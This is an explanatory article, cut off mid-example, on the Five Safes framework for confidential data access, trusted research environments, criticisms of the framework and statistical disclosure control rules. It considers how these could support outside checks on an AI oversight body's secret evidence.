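# The Five Safes, trusted research environments and outside checks on an AI oversight body's secret evidence

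## The Five Safes and how a trusted research environment works

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding who may use confidential data, for what purpose, where, in how much detail, and what may leave afterwards. The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) drew it up in 2003 to govern academic access to microdata, which are records about individual people or firms. Its best-known application is the trusted research environment (also called a secure data environment, research data centre or data enclave), a secure facility where approved researchers analyse confidential data that they cannot take away. Oversight bodies, the public bodies that evaluate, inspect or regulate advanced AI, also use confidential evidence. Such a body may conclude that a model is safe enough to release, or that a developer has broken a rule, from test results, security details and company papers too sensitive to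 publish, which leaves everyone else unable to see the basis for the conclusion. Could selected outsiders check it under similar controls, without the evidence being published?

### From four safes to five

In 2002, an academic who wanted to study ONS's business records had to go through long legal negotiations, because the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 made no provision for using businesses' returns beyond aggregate tables. Early in 2003, the ONS board received a proposal to make access more routine through a virtual research data centre, where academics would analyse microdata under controlled conditions. According to Green and Ritchie's *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (2023), the proposal came with a framework of four elements: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs.

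The original model described access to identified records in one laboratory and had no separate heading for the amount of detail in the data. ONS added "safe data" by 2008 so that the framework could cover all ONS data products, including files that anyone may download. Ritchie, in *The ‘Five Safes’*, dates the addition to 2007. American groups had adopted the model in 2005, before the change, and their version, often called the "portfolio model", still lacks the fifth element. ONS staff first called the framework the "ONS security model" or the "VML security model", after the office's Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The present name came from New Zealand in the early 2010s, and the guidance page *Using the Five Safes* credits the data laboratory at Statistics New Zealand.

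From there the framework spread quickly. The statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway now use its terms to describe their research facilities, and the French secure data centre applied them to its existing arrangements. Several groups have wanted to add more safes. The Australian Computer Society proposed five more, including "safe lifecycle", to cover changes in sensitivity over time, and "safe response", to cover dealing with accidents. Green and Ritchie welcome the questions these proposals raise but oppose adding safes, because the boundaries between the elements blur as their number grows, and planners can no longer consider each one separately.

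### Five questions and one judgement

The custodian is the body that holds the confidential material and controls access to it. Under the Five Safes, it has to answer five questions.

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? Purpose, lawfulness, ethics and public benefit belong here, and so does the fate of the data once the project ends.
- Safe people: can the custodian trust these users? They need the technical skill for the work, training in confidentiality, and a disposition to follow procedure.
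- Safe settings: how far does the place of access, physical or virtual, prevent unauthorised use and bring mistakes to light?
- Safe data: is the level of detail right, with enough for the project to go ahead and nothing it does not need?
- Safe outputs: could the results that leave the facility reveal something confidential?

In the early 2010s some organisations took "safe" in its everyday sense and thought an arrangement had to be safe under every heading. Ritchie answers that each safe is a scale. "Safe data", for example, is the scale on which the custodian judges the detail in the records, and a custodian can knowingly accept a low level of safety there if the other controls are strong. Ritchie compares the whole arrangement to a good meal out, which a Michelin-starred restaurant and a greasy spoon can both provide at very different prices and speeds.

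Green and Ritchie illustrate the point with one dataset that a custodian offers in three forms. The entries show how strong the controls are in each dimension.

| Control | Open file | Licensed download | Controlled use in a secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some (online application) | High (application with human review) |
| People | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
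| Settings | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated environment) |
| Outputs | None | None | High (staff review every output) |
| Data | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (for example, little geographical detail) | Minimal (de-identification only) |

Anyone can take the open file, including people with bad intentions, so all the protection has to come from how the data are prepared. Licence holders pose less risk, but they are sometimes careless or forgetful, and the custodian coarsens the records to allow for that. In the secure facility, the records keep almost all their detail. De-identified data lack names and other direct identifiers, but someone with the right outside information might still trace a record to a person, and the other four controls exist to deal with that possibility. An outside check on an oversight body would have to belong in the right-hand column, because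 heavy anonymisation would remove the details that support the body's conclusion.

Planners apply the Five Safes in two stages. They first consider each safe alone, assuming that the others can be brought to whatever standard the plan needs, so they can consider a project's purpose without settling the computer system at the same meeting. They then compare the five answers and check that the assumptions behind them are compatible, for example whether the training that the project lead had in mind is still enough for the system that the engineers have built. Ritchie recommends settling purpose, people and setting first and adjusting the detail in the data last, though as a habit rather than a rule.

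Green and Ritchie use notation to show why the second stage is needed. If people and setting were independent protections, safe use would be a simple function, *f*(people, setting), and a custodian could offset a weakness in one by strengthening the other. They hold that the true form is *f*(people | setting, setting | people), because the chance that a user makes a mistake depends on the computer system, and the strength of the system's controls depends on the user's training. Nobody has values to put into such a function, so Green and Ritchie treat the framework as an aid to judgement and distrust scores. Critics conclude from the same interdependence that one weak control can undo the other four.

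In either case, the framework is a set of headings, and the custodian makes the decisions and can work through all five headings and still decide badly. Green and Ritchie know of a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless because there is no standard to comply with.

### An invented project, from application to audit

Suppose Dr Hall, an economist at an English university, wants to know whether a regional training scheme raised the earnings of young people who left school at sixteen. She needs each person's school records linked to their tax records. A doctoral student, Amir, will write most of the code. They plan to work in the ONS Secure Research Service under the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, which allows public authorities to disclose de-identified information for accredited research.

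The two researchers must first be accredited. Hall has to give evidence of suitable qualifications or experience and may have to pass a course on the safe use of data, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. *ONS Safe Researcher Training (ONS-SRT)*, a page from the Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research (SCADR), says that the Authority has accredited only one such course under the Act and that it ends in an online test. Amir does not yet qualify for full accreditation, but ONS offers provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague at the same organisation supervises all his projects and accepts responsibility if he breaches his declaration. Hall signs as his supervisor, and both names go on a public register.

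The project needs its own approval. Hall sends her application to the support team at the Secure Research Service, which forwards it to the Research Accreditation Panel. Three panel members, at least one of them independent, review it. They want evidence that the research is lawful, ethically appropriate, transparent and in the public interest, that the data suit the question, and that everyone on the team is accredited. The departments that own the records must also agree. Approved projects go on a public register too, so anyone can find out that Hall is studying the training scheme and on what grounds.

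Next, separately accredited staff link the school and tax records and remove names and other direct identifiers. Under the legal test, the information must not specify anyone's identity, and it must not be reasonably likely that someone could deduce an identity from it, alone or together with other information. The second condition requires a judgement about what else a reader might know.

ONS tells applicants to the Secure Research Service that a project's most restrictive dataset sets the access level for the whole project, so if the tax extract is available only in a safe room, Hall and Amir must do all their work there. If all their datasets permit it, and the university has signed a connectivity agreement, they can log in from the office or from home. They may never log in from abroad. These conditions are mandatory, according to ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service*, and the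 service monitors use continuously. Universities add their own rules. The University of Surrey's *Security Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024) prohibits access from staff restaurants, coffee lounges, conference venues, trains and airport lounges. Inside the environment, the two researchers can read individual records and run any analysis the project allows, but they cannot copy files out.

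After some months Amir asks for the release of a regression and a table of average earnings by district. Anything he wants to take out counts as an output, whether a table, a paragraph of description or a full paper. The files wait behind an airlock, a technical gate that opens only when staff have approved them. Officers at ONS carry out this output checking, reading every request to see whether the output fits the aims of the project and protects the people in the data, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. One district in Amir's table has only two trainees, so either of them could double the published average, subtract their own pay and learn the other's. The officer refuses the table, Amir merges the district with its neighbour, and the officer approves the second version. The rules for such cases make up the field of statistical disclosure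 control.

The supervision does not stop at release. ONS may investigate a suspected breach and impose penalties where the investigation concludes that they would help to protect the data. The UK Data Service's *Licence Compliance Policy* sets out graded levels of penalty for another large archive. At the University of Surrey a user who suspects a breach has 24 hours to report it, and silence costs a six-month ban that can become permanent. Criminal law stands behind all this. If Hall published information from which a person's identity could be deduced, and did so knowingly or recklessly, she could face up to two years in prison; an honest slip would not meet that test. (Disclosures of tax data fall under a separate section, where the prosecution need not prove recklessness but the accused has a defence of reasonable belief.)

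The UK Statistics Authority counted more than 6,400 accredited researchers, 12 accredited environments and nearly 1,300 projects in *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on revised accreditation criteria that closed in October 2026. The Secure Research Service alone had about 1,900 active researchers, 800 live projects and 142 datasets when ADR UK described it in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*.

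The panel approved Hall's purpose, and the officer approved her tables after checking what they reveal about individuals, but nobody in this sequence has checked whether her conclusions are right. Referees, and other researchers who apply for the same data, are left to judge whether the training scheme raised anyone's earnings.

### Two flows of information

*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, by the statisticians Bailie and Gong (2025), gives the clearest account of how the five elements fit together. It distinguishes the custodian's transfer of data to a limited set of people from the release of outputs to the general public. "People" and "data" describe the transfer, "outputs" describes the release, and "projects" and "settings" are conditions on the transfer. Hall's project included both, the transfer when the linked records became available to her and the release when the airlock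 opened. An open file involves only a release. There is only a transfer when a licensed user downloads records and never publishes anything.

This distinction explains why Green and Ritchie place all the protection of an open file under "data", while Bailie and Gong rate control over its data as low and control over its outputs as very high. Both accounts describe the same file and safeguards, but Bailie and Gong count the published file as the output and use "data" only for the raw records behind it.

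They also make explicit some things that custodians usually take for granted and that matter directly when the model is used for outside checks, including who sends the results. When a researcher works in an enclave, the researcher and custodian negotiate what reaches the public, and a Five Safes assessment does not record which of them is the sender. This hardly matters for Hall, but if the output were a verdict on the custodian's own work, the custodian would control its release.

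A Five Safes assessment is also a self-assessment, because the office that shares the data judges its own arrangements. The five headings don't cover how the public regards that office.

Bailie and Gong also note that the framework assumes every flow is statistical. They define a flow as statistical if the sender intends it to describe a population rather than the particular entities the information came from. Hall, for example, has no interest in any single school leaver. A person checking an oversight body's evidence would often want to know about one model or one company, which is the kind of fact that output checkers have learned to hold back.

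### Rooms, remote desktops and code sent to the records

Facilities differ most in how much of the confidential material a researcher ever sees.

In a physical enclave, researchers work in a supervised room, as they do at the US Census Bureau's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers and in the network that Statistics Canada supports. A virtual enclave, such as the Australian Bureau of Statistics' DataLab, offers the same records through a remote desktop. The data and computing stay on the custodian's server, and the user receives only an image of the screen. The custodian cannot fully oversee the room around the user, and Bailie and Gong report that statistical agencies still debate whether virtual enclaves are safe enough. The ONS rules about safe rooms and home access amount to a compromise, decided separately for each dataset.

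A validation server lets researchers analyse confidential records without seeing them. The custodian produces a synthetic dataset, an artificial file with a similar structure and patterns to the original. Researchers develop their analysis on the synthetic file and send the program to the custodian, whose staff run it on the confidential data and release the results after a disclosure review. The US Census Bureau did this with its Survey of Income and Program Participation. It joined nine rounds of the survey, from 1984 to 2008, to earnings records from the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service, and built a synthetic version of the combined file. Approved researchers worked on the synthetic version through a server at Cornell University, which closed in September 2022. The Bureau ran their code on the confidential combined file, which it calls the Gold Standard File.

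OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English general-practice records, takes the idea of sending code to the data further. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, from the University of Oxford group behind the platform, describes the design as it stood when projects still needed a COVID-19 purpose. The platform reached the records of more than 58 million people. Those records stayed where they already were, on the secure servers of the companies that supply record systems to doctors. A researcher wrote a study in code, tested it on dummy data, and submitted it to run on the real records. Four levels of access separated the people involved:

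- At level 1, only developers at the record companies could reach the raw records.
- At level 2, a few OpenSAFELY engineers could reach a version with codes in place of identifiers.
- At level 3, a few OpenSAFELY staff could inspect the patient-level extract for a given study, to assess its quality.
- At level 4, the researcher saw aggregate results and nothing else.

Researchers had to choose from a set of variables that the platform's staff had specified beforehand, and could not run arbitrary queries on the records. Two trained people independently checked each output before release. OpenSAFELY's most unusual feature is that it publishes a log of the code that runs against patient data and the code itself, either immediately or within a year. Readers without access to patient records can therefore see what questions researchers investigated, including those whose answers were never published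 in a journal.

These designs protect the records but make them harder to check. Someone at a remote desktop can scroll through the records and notice that a variable changes meaning halfway down or that a month is missing, whereas someone who sees only synthetic data or aggregates has to rely on the custodian's staff to notice. That may be acceptable in medical research, where the records concern patients and the staff have every reason to want clean data, but it is a more serious drawback when the quality of the custodian's evidence is itself in doubt.

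### The legal footings

Under the UK Act, a disclosure that meets the conditions does not breach any duty of confidence the authority owes, which removes a common reason for refusing to share data. Companies count as persons under the Act, so its rules on identity protect firms as well as individuals. The Act also lets a researcher show unreleased results to an accredited reviewer before publication. Without that provision, output checking could itself be an unlawful disclosure. Bodies that provide health services or adult social care cannot use the Act to share information they hold in that role, so health platforms such as OpenSAFELY have depended on other powers.

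Australia attempted a general law, the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which turned the Five Safes into five "data sharing principles" for the federal government and created a National Data Commissioner to accredit users. It has had little effect. By mid-2024 officials had used it to build one dataset, the National Disability Data Asset, according to iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat*. In the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), the independent reviewer Stephen King concluded that the Act had not achieved its objectives, largely because the scheme was complex and prescriptive, and custodians could ignore it and had unlimited discretion to refuse requests. King would keep the law only if Parliament amends it substantially. It lapses on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament intervenes. In May 2026 the government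 was still preparing its response, according to a briefing for a budget hearing, the Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026). The Commissioner had by then accredited 41 organisations.

The European Union will require holders of health records to make them available for research and other secondary uses under the European Health Data Space Regulation, which has been in force since March 2025. National access bodies will issue permits for these uses, and permit holders will have to work inside a secure processing environment, from which they may download only non-personal data. Most of these provisions apply from March 2029, so there is no operating experience yet.

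The Australian scheme failed even though its accreditation worked; King's review found accreditation valuable and recommended keeping it. The law put no pressure on custodians to agree to share data. British law has the same gap, since research use under the 2017 Act is always at the data owner's discretion. If an outside check depends on the consent of the body under examination, that body can refuse it, and nothing in the Five Safes prevents this.

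### What an outsider might check

"Checking" a conclusion can mean at least three things, and a facility that serves one of them well may be useless for another.

A reproduction check tests whether the stated method, run on the stated data, gives the stated result. Another accredited economist could run Hall's code on her extract and compare the figures. Trusted research environments suit this work, provided that the custodian keeps the extract and the code. For an oversight body, the equivalent would be rerunning the scoring of a model's test answers to see whether it gives the announced failure rate.

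An inference check tests whether the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it, including under other reasonable methods. Hall compared trainees with school leavers in neighbouring districts. The gain in earnings might shrink or vanish with a different comparison group, even though her code would still reproduce her original result exactly. The checker needs to be able to try analyses that nobody listed in advance, which requires a broad project approval and a setting that permits exploration. When checking an oversight body's evidence, the checker would ask whether a low failure rate on those particular tests is a good reason to call the model safe to release.

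A completeness check tests whether the material shown to the checker is genuine and is all the relevant material. Hall cannot do this from her desk. If a department left out a year of school leavers, or altered the file before it reached ONS, the dataset would still look tidy to her. The principle of safe data makes the check harder, because the custodian deliberately supplies only what the approved project needs. Researchers mostly accept this, since a statistical office seldom has much at stake in whether a training scheme worked. But an oversight body would be the custodian of the evidence for its own decision. A checker could reproduce every figure in the file the body supplied, agree with every inference, and still know nothing about the test runs the body had left out.

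## The dispute over whether the five controls support one another

A custodian may justify letting researchers see nearly complete records by pointing to strict vetting, a strictly closed computer system and strict output checking. Critics say the five controls are too closely connected for strength in some to make up for weakness in another.

### The graphic equaliser

Defenders often compare the framework to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a sound system that raise or lower each frequency band. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes* (2016), credit the comparison to Steve McEachern of the Australian Data Archive. It is still in use, and Ed Humpherson, who heads the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), heard it from the leaders of an ONS data service, who told him not to treat the safes as separate minimum standards.

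A dispute about remote job systems, where researchers send in code and receive results, illustrates how the sliders work. One group of statisticians found that the results could leak information and proposed restrictions on outputs. Ritchie replied that the researchers were the real source of the risk, so controls on people might do more good. Green and Ritchie cite the exchange as an example of a problem with more than one solution.

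Controls can also strengthen one another. Desai and colleagues argue that researchers who understand the reasons for the rules can work in a more relaxed environment, which gives them less cause to look for ways round the rules. Training also reduces the work of output checking, because researchers submit fewer doubtful tables. But they also note in the same paper that controls other than those on the data "tend to move in step". Facilities that check outputs strictly usually vet people strictly too. Most practical experience is therefore of detailed data offset by four strong controls together, and there is much less experience of a strong setting making up for weak vetting.

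The defenders have caused some of the confusion themselves. Desai and colleagues put the heading "Dimensions are independent" over a passage that calls independence essential to the framework's usability. Seven years later, Green and Ritchie wrote that independence is one of the few things the safes "very definitely" lack. The two statements are compatible because the earlier paper is about decisions and the later one is about failures. Whether epidemiology is a proper use of a dataset, for example, should not depend on which software the analyst will use. Failures are connected, since a badly trained user makes every computer system less secure. A custodian can still take the decisions one at a time, but a reader of the earlier paper could easily have missed the distinction.

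### The case against each safe

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, begin by criticising the word "safe". A custodian could make people perfectly safe by admitting nobody, and data perfectly safe by deleting them. Any lesser degree of safety is a point on an undefined scale, which different organisations can't be expected to interpret the same way. Green and Ritchie reply that this is a straw man because it treats a scale as an absolute standard. Their reply is only half fair. The critics do complain that the word suggests an absolute state, but they also write that safety lies on a continuum, and they object that the continuum has no units. Cryptographers, by comparison, rate a key by how long it should hold and against what kind of attacker, while the term "safe data" specifies neither. Green and Ritchie accept that the scales have no units and consider this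 a strength, so the remaining disagreement is about whether units are possible.

On people, the critics point out that intelligence agencies spend heavily on vetting and some vetted staff betray them anyway. Motives can change after someone is vetted. Simple curiosity about a neighbour or a former partner can also lead to a breach, and the temptation grows as the chance of getting caught shrinks. The defenders concede much of this. Desai and colleagues know of no hard evidence that job titles or publication lists predict trustworthiness, and they suspect that more senior researchers are less trustworthy. In their experience, most breaches by academics are mistakes, and the next largest group comes from researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient. Training is a sensible response to both, but a poor one to someone who wants the material for its own sake. That motive is rare with survey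 records but would be a real possibility with the security details of an advanced AI model.

Culnane and colleagues argue that because applicants write their own project descriptions, someone who plans to misuse the data will describe a harmless study. They add that someone who openly proposed a harmful one would hardly have passed as a safe person. Projects also change after approval. A company without access might persuade approved researchers to run an extra analysis for it, or to link its own records to theirs. Culnane and colleagues would keep project review as a minimum but want it repeated, with serious consequences for breaking the terms. Their argument about dishonest applicants doesn't address the ordinary work of an approval panel, which is to turn down honest proposals that are unlawful or have no public benefit.

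The critics think better of settings, at least physical ones. A secure room adds a lot of protection, though continuous auditing and checks on results make it expensive. A remote desktop prevents the loss of a data file when someone steals a laptop, but the user can record the screen and use software to turn the images back into data. The critics admit that this would be costly and risky for the thief. An analyst can also leave a guarded room with whatever they can memorise, and Culnane and Rubinstein had earlier described a weakness in an ONS record-linkage method that could have let an analyst target an individual in this way. An analyst can memorise very little of a million tax records, but an oversight body's secret might be a single sentence on how to get past a model's safeguards, and no setting could stop a checker from remembering it.

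They object that the framework's controls on data and outputs give custodians no reason to prefer strong technical measures. Removing names has repeatedly failed to prevent re-identification. A once-popular alternative, k-anonymity, ensures that at least *k* records share any given set of identifying characteristics, but researchers found attacks on that too. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a released result, gives much firmer guarantees. Yet a custodian can adopt the Five Safes, use the weakest method available and declare the data safe. Green and Ritchie reply that the fault then lies in the implementation. They even supply a parody of a governance plan, in which trusted acquaintances promise to look after undiluted data, and they agree that it uses the Five Safes.

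This reply protects the framework's reputation but weakens its value as assurance. If a careless custodian can follow the framework faithfully, an outsider learns very little from hearing that a custodian follows it, and has to ask what the custodian did under each heading. The critics also go too far when they say that robust methods such as differential privacy, applied to aggregate statistics, remove the need for the Five Safes. Researchers in a secure facility still read the raw records, and somebody still has to decide which researchers to admit. Bailie and Gong observe that differential privacy covers only parts of the "data" and "outputs" headings.

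Rules that depend on conduct are also weak because a breach may leave no trace. Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), in *Consultation Response “Data Availability and Transparency Bill”*, describe a company that receives government records for an approved purpose, trains an advertising model on them and then deletes the records, leaving nothing for an inspector to find. They accept that such rules may be adequate for users who depend on future access, but call this a weak threat model. The example is less persuasive for a trusted research environment, because the trained model would have to pass the airlock.

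### A house of cards

Culnane and colleagues then test the equaliser on one case, asking whether the other four controls could compensate if the custodian has not vetted a person well.

A secure room would not help, since secure rooms admit only well-vetted people, and a remote desktop depends on the user's cooperation. A stricter project review would rely on the user's own description of the project, and a later ban would not undo the harm. The custodian could coarsen the data further, but that would make them less useful for an uncertain gain in protection. Strict rules on outputs would bind only a user who submits outputs for checking. The critics conclude that the framework is like a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down some or all of the other controls. They think a failure in people undermines everything, but they find it hard to see how a failure in projects could undermine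 people.

Green and Ritchie also think the controls depend on each other, so the remaining dispute is about how much protection is left when one fails. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose someone tries to take confidential records out of a facility and must get past three controls: people, settings and outputs. Each control fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

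If there is also a 5% chance that the intruder has borrowed a colleague's login, the people and settings controls can fail together, because the custodian vetted and trained the colleague and the computer accepts the password. In the other 95% of cases, the two controls fail independently, each with a 10% chance. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0595, or about 6%. The output check reduces this to about 0.6%.

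| Toy assumptions (invented figures) | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Three unrelated controls, each failing 10% of the time | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a 5% chance of a borrowed login | 0.6% |
| Borrowed login possible; settings otherwise fail half as often | 0.55% |
| Borrowed login possible; output check fails half as often | 0.3% |
| Chance of a borrowed login cut from 5% to 1% | 0.2% |
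| 5% chance of a borrowed login and no output check | 6% |

Neither the equaliser nor the house fits the table well. With the borrowed login, the risk is six times what simple multiplication gives, so a custodian who relied on the equaliser would badly underestimate it. Moving the "settings" slider does almost nothing, because better settings do not stop someone with a valid password. But the house does not fall down either, because the output check fails for different reasons and still stops nine attempts in ten after the people and settings controls have both gone. The guidance page *Using the Five Safes* classes projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical ones. The toy figures suggest why a custodian would want some of each, but they overstate the protection from the output check, which covers only the files that a user submits. The last row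 of the table is the relevant one for an intruder who photographs the screen.

### Whether anyone can calculate the real figure

Tam (2021), in *On a disclosure probability statement for the 5 safes framework*, offers a serious version of this arithmetic. Under conditions Tam calls mild, the probability of disclosure is at most the smallest probability under any one of the five controls, multiplied by the risk ratios of the other four. (A risk ratio compares the chance of an event with and without some factor.) A statistical office could then compute this upper limit for every combination of controls and choose among them. Green and Ritchie object that the analysis assumes the controls are independent, which they are not in the case of the borrowed login.

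They have other reasons to distrust any such score. There is no unit for the worth of a project, let alone one that also measures training. Risk does not change smoothly from one form of access to another, because a secure facility and a licensed download fail in different ways. Software can calculate a dataset's disclosure risk to many decimal places, but only after an analyst has assumed the attacker's motive, time and outside knowledge. People also change their behaviour in response to the controls. The public tends to believe a number more readily than a description, whatever the number's quality.

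Green and Ritchie are right about the numbers, and no custodian could fill in the toy table from records. But a custodian can ask, without measuring anything, which single event would defeat two controls at once. The five headings do not prompt that question, because each directs attention to one control, and Green and Ritchie would leave it to the joint review at the end of planning. Their reply does not answer this part of the house-of-cards objection, though a custodian can address it by adding the question to that review.

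### Proposals to rank the safes or add to them

If the safes are unequal, one remedy is to rank them. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, describe a training exercise in which participants do this, and over the years people have made good arguments for putting each of the five first. Ritchie and Tava lean towards projects because they are asking whether access is justified. In the long Australian consultation on data sharing, most worries were about purpose: who decides what is in the public interest, and what stops data approved for one use from being passed on for another. In Ritchie and Tava's ranking, projects raise the conceptual questions, then people, settings and outputs put the answers into practice, and the detail in the data comes last. Culnane and colleagues are concerned with attackers and how access could go wrong, so they put people near the top.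 They also find projects hard to put into operation.

OSR has recommended a review of the framework, and according to its *Data Sharing and Linkage for the Public Good*, the UK Statistics Authority and the Research Accreditation Panel have committed to engaging with the recommendation. Humpherson has tentatively suggested changing "safe projects" to "safe programmes". A researcher who suspects a link between wealth and health may not know in advance which variables matter. Under project approval, they have to apply again whenever their first choice proves wrong, whereas approval for a programme would cover the whole area. Ritchie told Humpherson that the present system encourages researchers to ask for as much data as possible at the start, because changing the request later takes so long. Approval by programme would also suit an inference check on an oversight body's evidence.

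Other proposals would add to the list. A UK health data alliance wanted "safe return", so that a hospital could re-identify a patient whose results showed a need for treatment. Groos and van Veen proposed "safe law", arguing that compliance with the law is an absolute requirement and cannot be one adjustable control among several. Green and Ritchie put the law under "projects" and say that modern data protection law itself avoids absolute standards. They are less sure where to put AI systems, which might belong under people, settings or outputs, and think the debate is useful in itself.

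### The legal objection from Australia

The legal question has mattered most in practice in Australia, where Parliament turned the safes into statutory principles. Hildenbrand (2025), in *Data Sharing in the Australian Public Sector after the Optus and Medibank Incidents*, compares those principles with the *Privacy Act 1988*, which requires agencies to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. After large breaches at Sony and the marketing company Epsilon, the privacy regulator found that both had taken reasonable steps, partly because they complied with ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It found against the dating site Ashley Madison, which had safeguards but no coherent system for managing them. The Five Safes don't require compliance with such a standard, so an official could apply all five principles and still fall short of the Privacy Act.

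Hildenbrand adds that ONS devised the framework for confidential business records, while Australian agencies now use it to share information about identifiable people. Hildenbrand also says the framework leaves mid-level public servants to make subjective judgements for which they have no established training. Britain's Department for Education believed it was following the Five Safes while it shared children's personal information with companies in breach of privacy law.

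Hildenbrand accuses Green and Ritchie of dismissing their critics without analysis. The criticism is sound on the law, because privacy statutes may be flexible about the means of protection but are usually definite about the purposes they permit. The defenders have a better answer on security standards than Hildenbrand allows. Green and Ritchie give ISO 27001 as an example of what a regulator could require under "settings", and British law adds separate accreditation to the five headings. The Australian critique is also mostly about agencies that share data with one another, and a facility that keeps the data avoids some of that risk. The headings still need an outside standard behind them, and someone other than the custodian to enforce it.

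### Appropriate flows instead of total risk

Bailie and Gong propose to stop adding up risk. They read the Five Safes through contextual integrity, a theory in which a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of its setting. A patient's test result, for instance, may properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. The theory describes each flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and "transmission principle" (the conditions attached to the flow). The five headings supply most of these. For example, the "people" are the recipients, and "data" covers the subjects and the type of information.

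This reading explains an oddity in the equaliser. Custodians accept weaker controls for a project of great public value because that value is a reason to tolerate the risk. As Bailie and Gong note, it does not make a leak any less likely. The "projects" slider therefore works differently from the others, and a custodian who treats them all as protection may mistake a project's public value for a safeguard.

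Contextual integrity also offers an alternative to relying on expert habit when deciding how strict each control should be. Researchers in the field use interviews and surveys about short invented scenarios to find out which information flows people consider appropriate, and a statistical office could do the same. Bailie and Gong say that their approach sidesteps the house-of-cards objection, whether or not the objection is valid. The approach leaves that objection unanswered, because someone with a borrowed password can still divert a flow that is entirely appropriate on paper.

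Contextual integrity also reveals a gap in how the Five Safes deals with the release of results. A Five Safes assessment treats every release to "the general public" alike, whether the result appears on a newspaper's front page or deep inside a long policy document. This matters little for Dr Hall's training scheme, but an oversight body that disliked a checker's verdict could approve it for release and then publish it where few people would look.

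## Rules and theorems on what a released result can reveal

Output checkers have more mathematics to work with than anyone else who applies the Five Safes. They have practical rules they can apply to a table in minutes. They also have theorems, which are less reassuring, about what a reader can deduce by combining many results.

### Minimum counts

The most common rule is a threshold, the smallest number of people or firms that any published figure may be based on. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), a trusted research environment for long-running population studies, sets it at ten. According to UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, reviewers reject any table, chart or text that includes a count below ten, including zero. They also reject any percentage that represents fewer than ten people.

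Only a threshold of three has a clear statistical argument behind it. A cell of one describes one person, and a cell of two, like the small district in Amir's table, exposes each person to the other. In a cell of three, nobody can work out another person's data alone, although two people could work out the third's together. Ritchie's *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (2023) explains that most organisations now use five or ten to leave a margin of error and to make it harder to expose people by subtracting one table from another. Nobody has derived the number ten from anything, and Ritchie calls the choice of threshold an unsolved problem in *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been* (2022).

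Large counts can also disclose information about individuals. If all 40 students in a survey say they have taken cannabis, anyone who knows that a friend took part learns that the friend said they had. Checkers call this class disclosure, which is why they check zeros and cells that contain everyone. They allow counts that had to be zero, such as the number of mothers aged eight.

### Totals that one firm dominates

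Suppose twelve firms in a region make a certain component, with a combined turnover of £1,000 million. The largest turns over £900 million, the second £60 million, and the other ten share £40 million. The total passes a threshold of ten firms. But the second firm can subtract its own £60 million and conclude that the largest firm turns over at most £940 million, which is within 5% of the true figure.

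Dominance rules exist to catch such cases. One of them is the p% rule, which Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020) set out in *Understanding output checking*. The checker lists the contributions from largest to smallest, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and releases the total only if

x₃ + x₄ + … + xₙ ≥ (p/100) × x₁.

The left-hand side is the amount by which the second firm would overestimate the largest firm's turnover. If the custodian sets p at 10, the small firms must contribute at least £90 million between them. They contribute £40 million, so the checker refuses the total. If they had contributed £120 million, the second firm's estimate would have been 13% too high and the checker could have approved the total. An alternative, the N,K rule, requires the largest N contributors to make up less than K% of the total. In this example, the top two make up 96%.

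Nobody can see dominance in the finished table, because a total of £1,000 million doesn't show how much each contributor earned. Someone has to run the dominance test on the underlying records, and Green and colleagues report that researchers often ignore this test.

### Hiding a cell so that it stays hidden

A reader can often restore a blanked-out cell from the totals. Ritchie works through an example about graduates, with a threshold of ten.

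| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

The checker has to hide the 8 and the 4. But anyone could recover the 8 by subtracting 21 from 29, so the checker also hides the 21 and the 18, although neither is a risk in itself. This is called secondary suppression. Readers can still work out that the two smaller groups contain 12 women between them, but not how many are in each group.

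Other figures in the same table can reveal a suppressed count. Ritchie's version includes average salaries of £40,473 for women from universities, £39,632 for those from colleges and £40,241 for those from vocational schools. If the table also gave the correct average for all 116 women, £40,407, the 12 could only be divided into eight and four. Ritchie therefore calls it good practice to remove the figures attached to a suppressed count. Suppression that a reader could reverse is among the most common reasons UK LLC refuses a request.

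Many results need much less attention. Ritchie sorts statistics into fourteen groups according to the risks they share, and regression coefficients belong to a low-risk group because each one blends so many records. For the regression that Amir wanted to take out of the ONS service, a checker would confirm that the observations comfortably outnumber the coefficients, and that the model is not a table in disguise. (A regression that contains only categories, in every possible combination, gives back the average for each cell.)

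### Subtracting one table from another

Two tables can satisfy all these rules and still identify someone when a reader compares them. Suppose a researcher publishes depression figures for patients in a small area, first for all ages and later for those under 90.

| Patients in the area | With depression | Without depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Under 90 | 12 | 11 | 23 |
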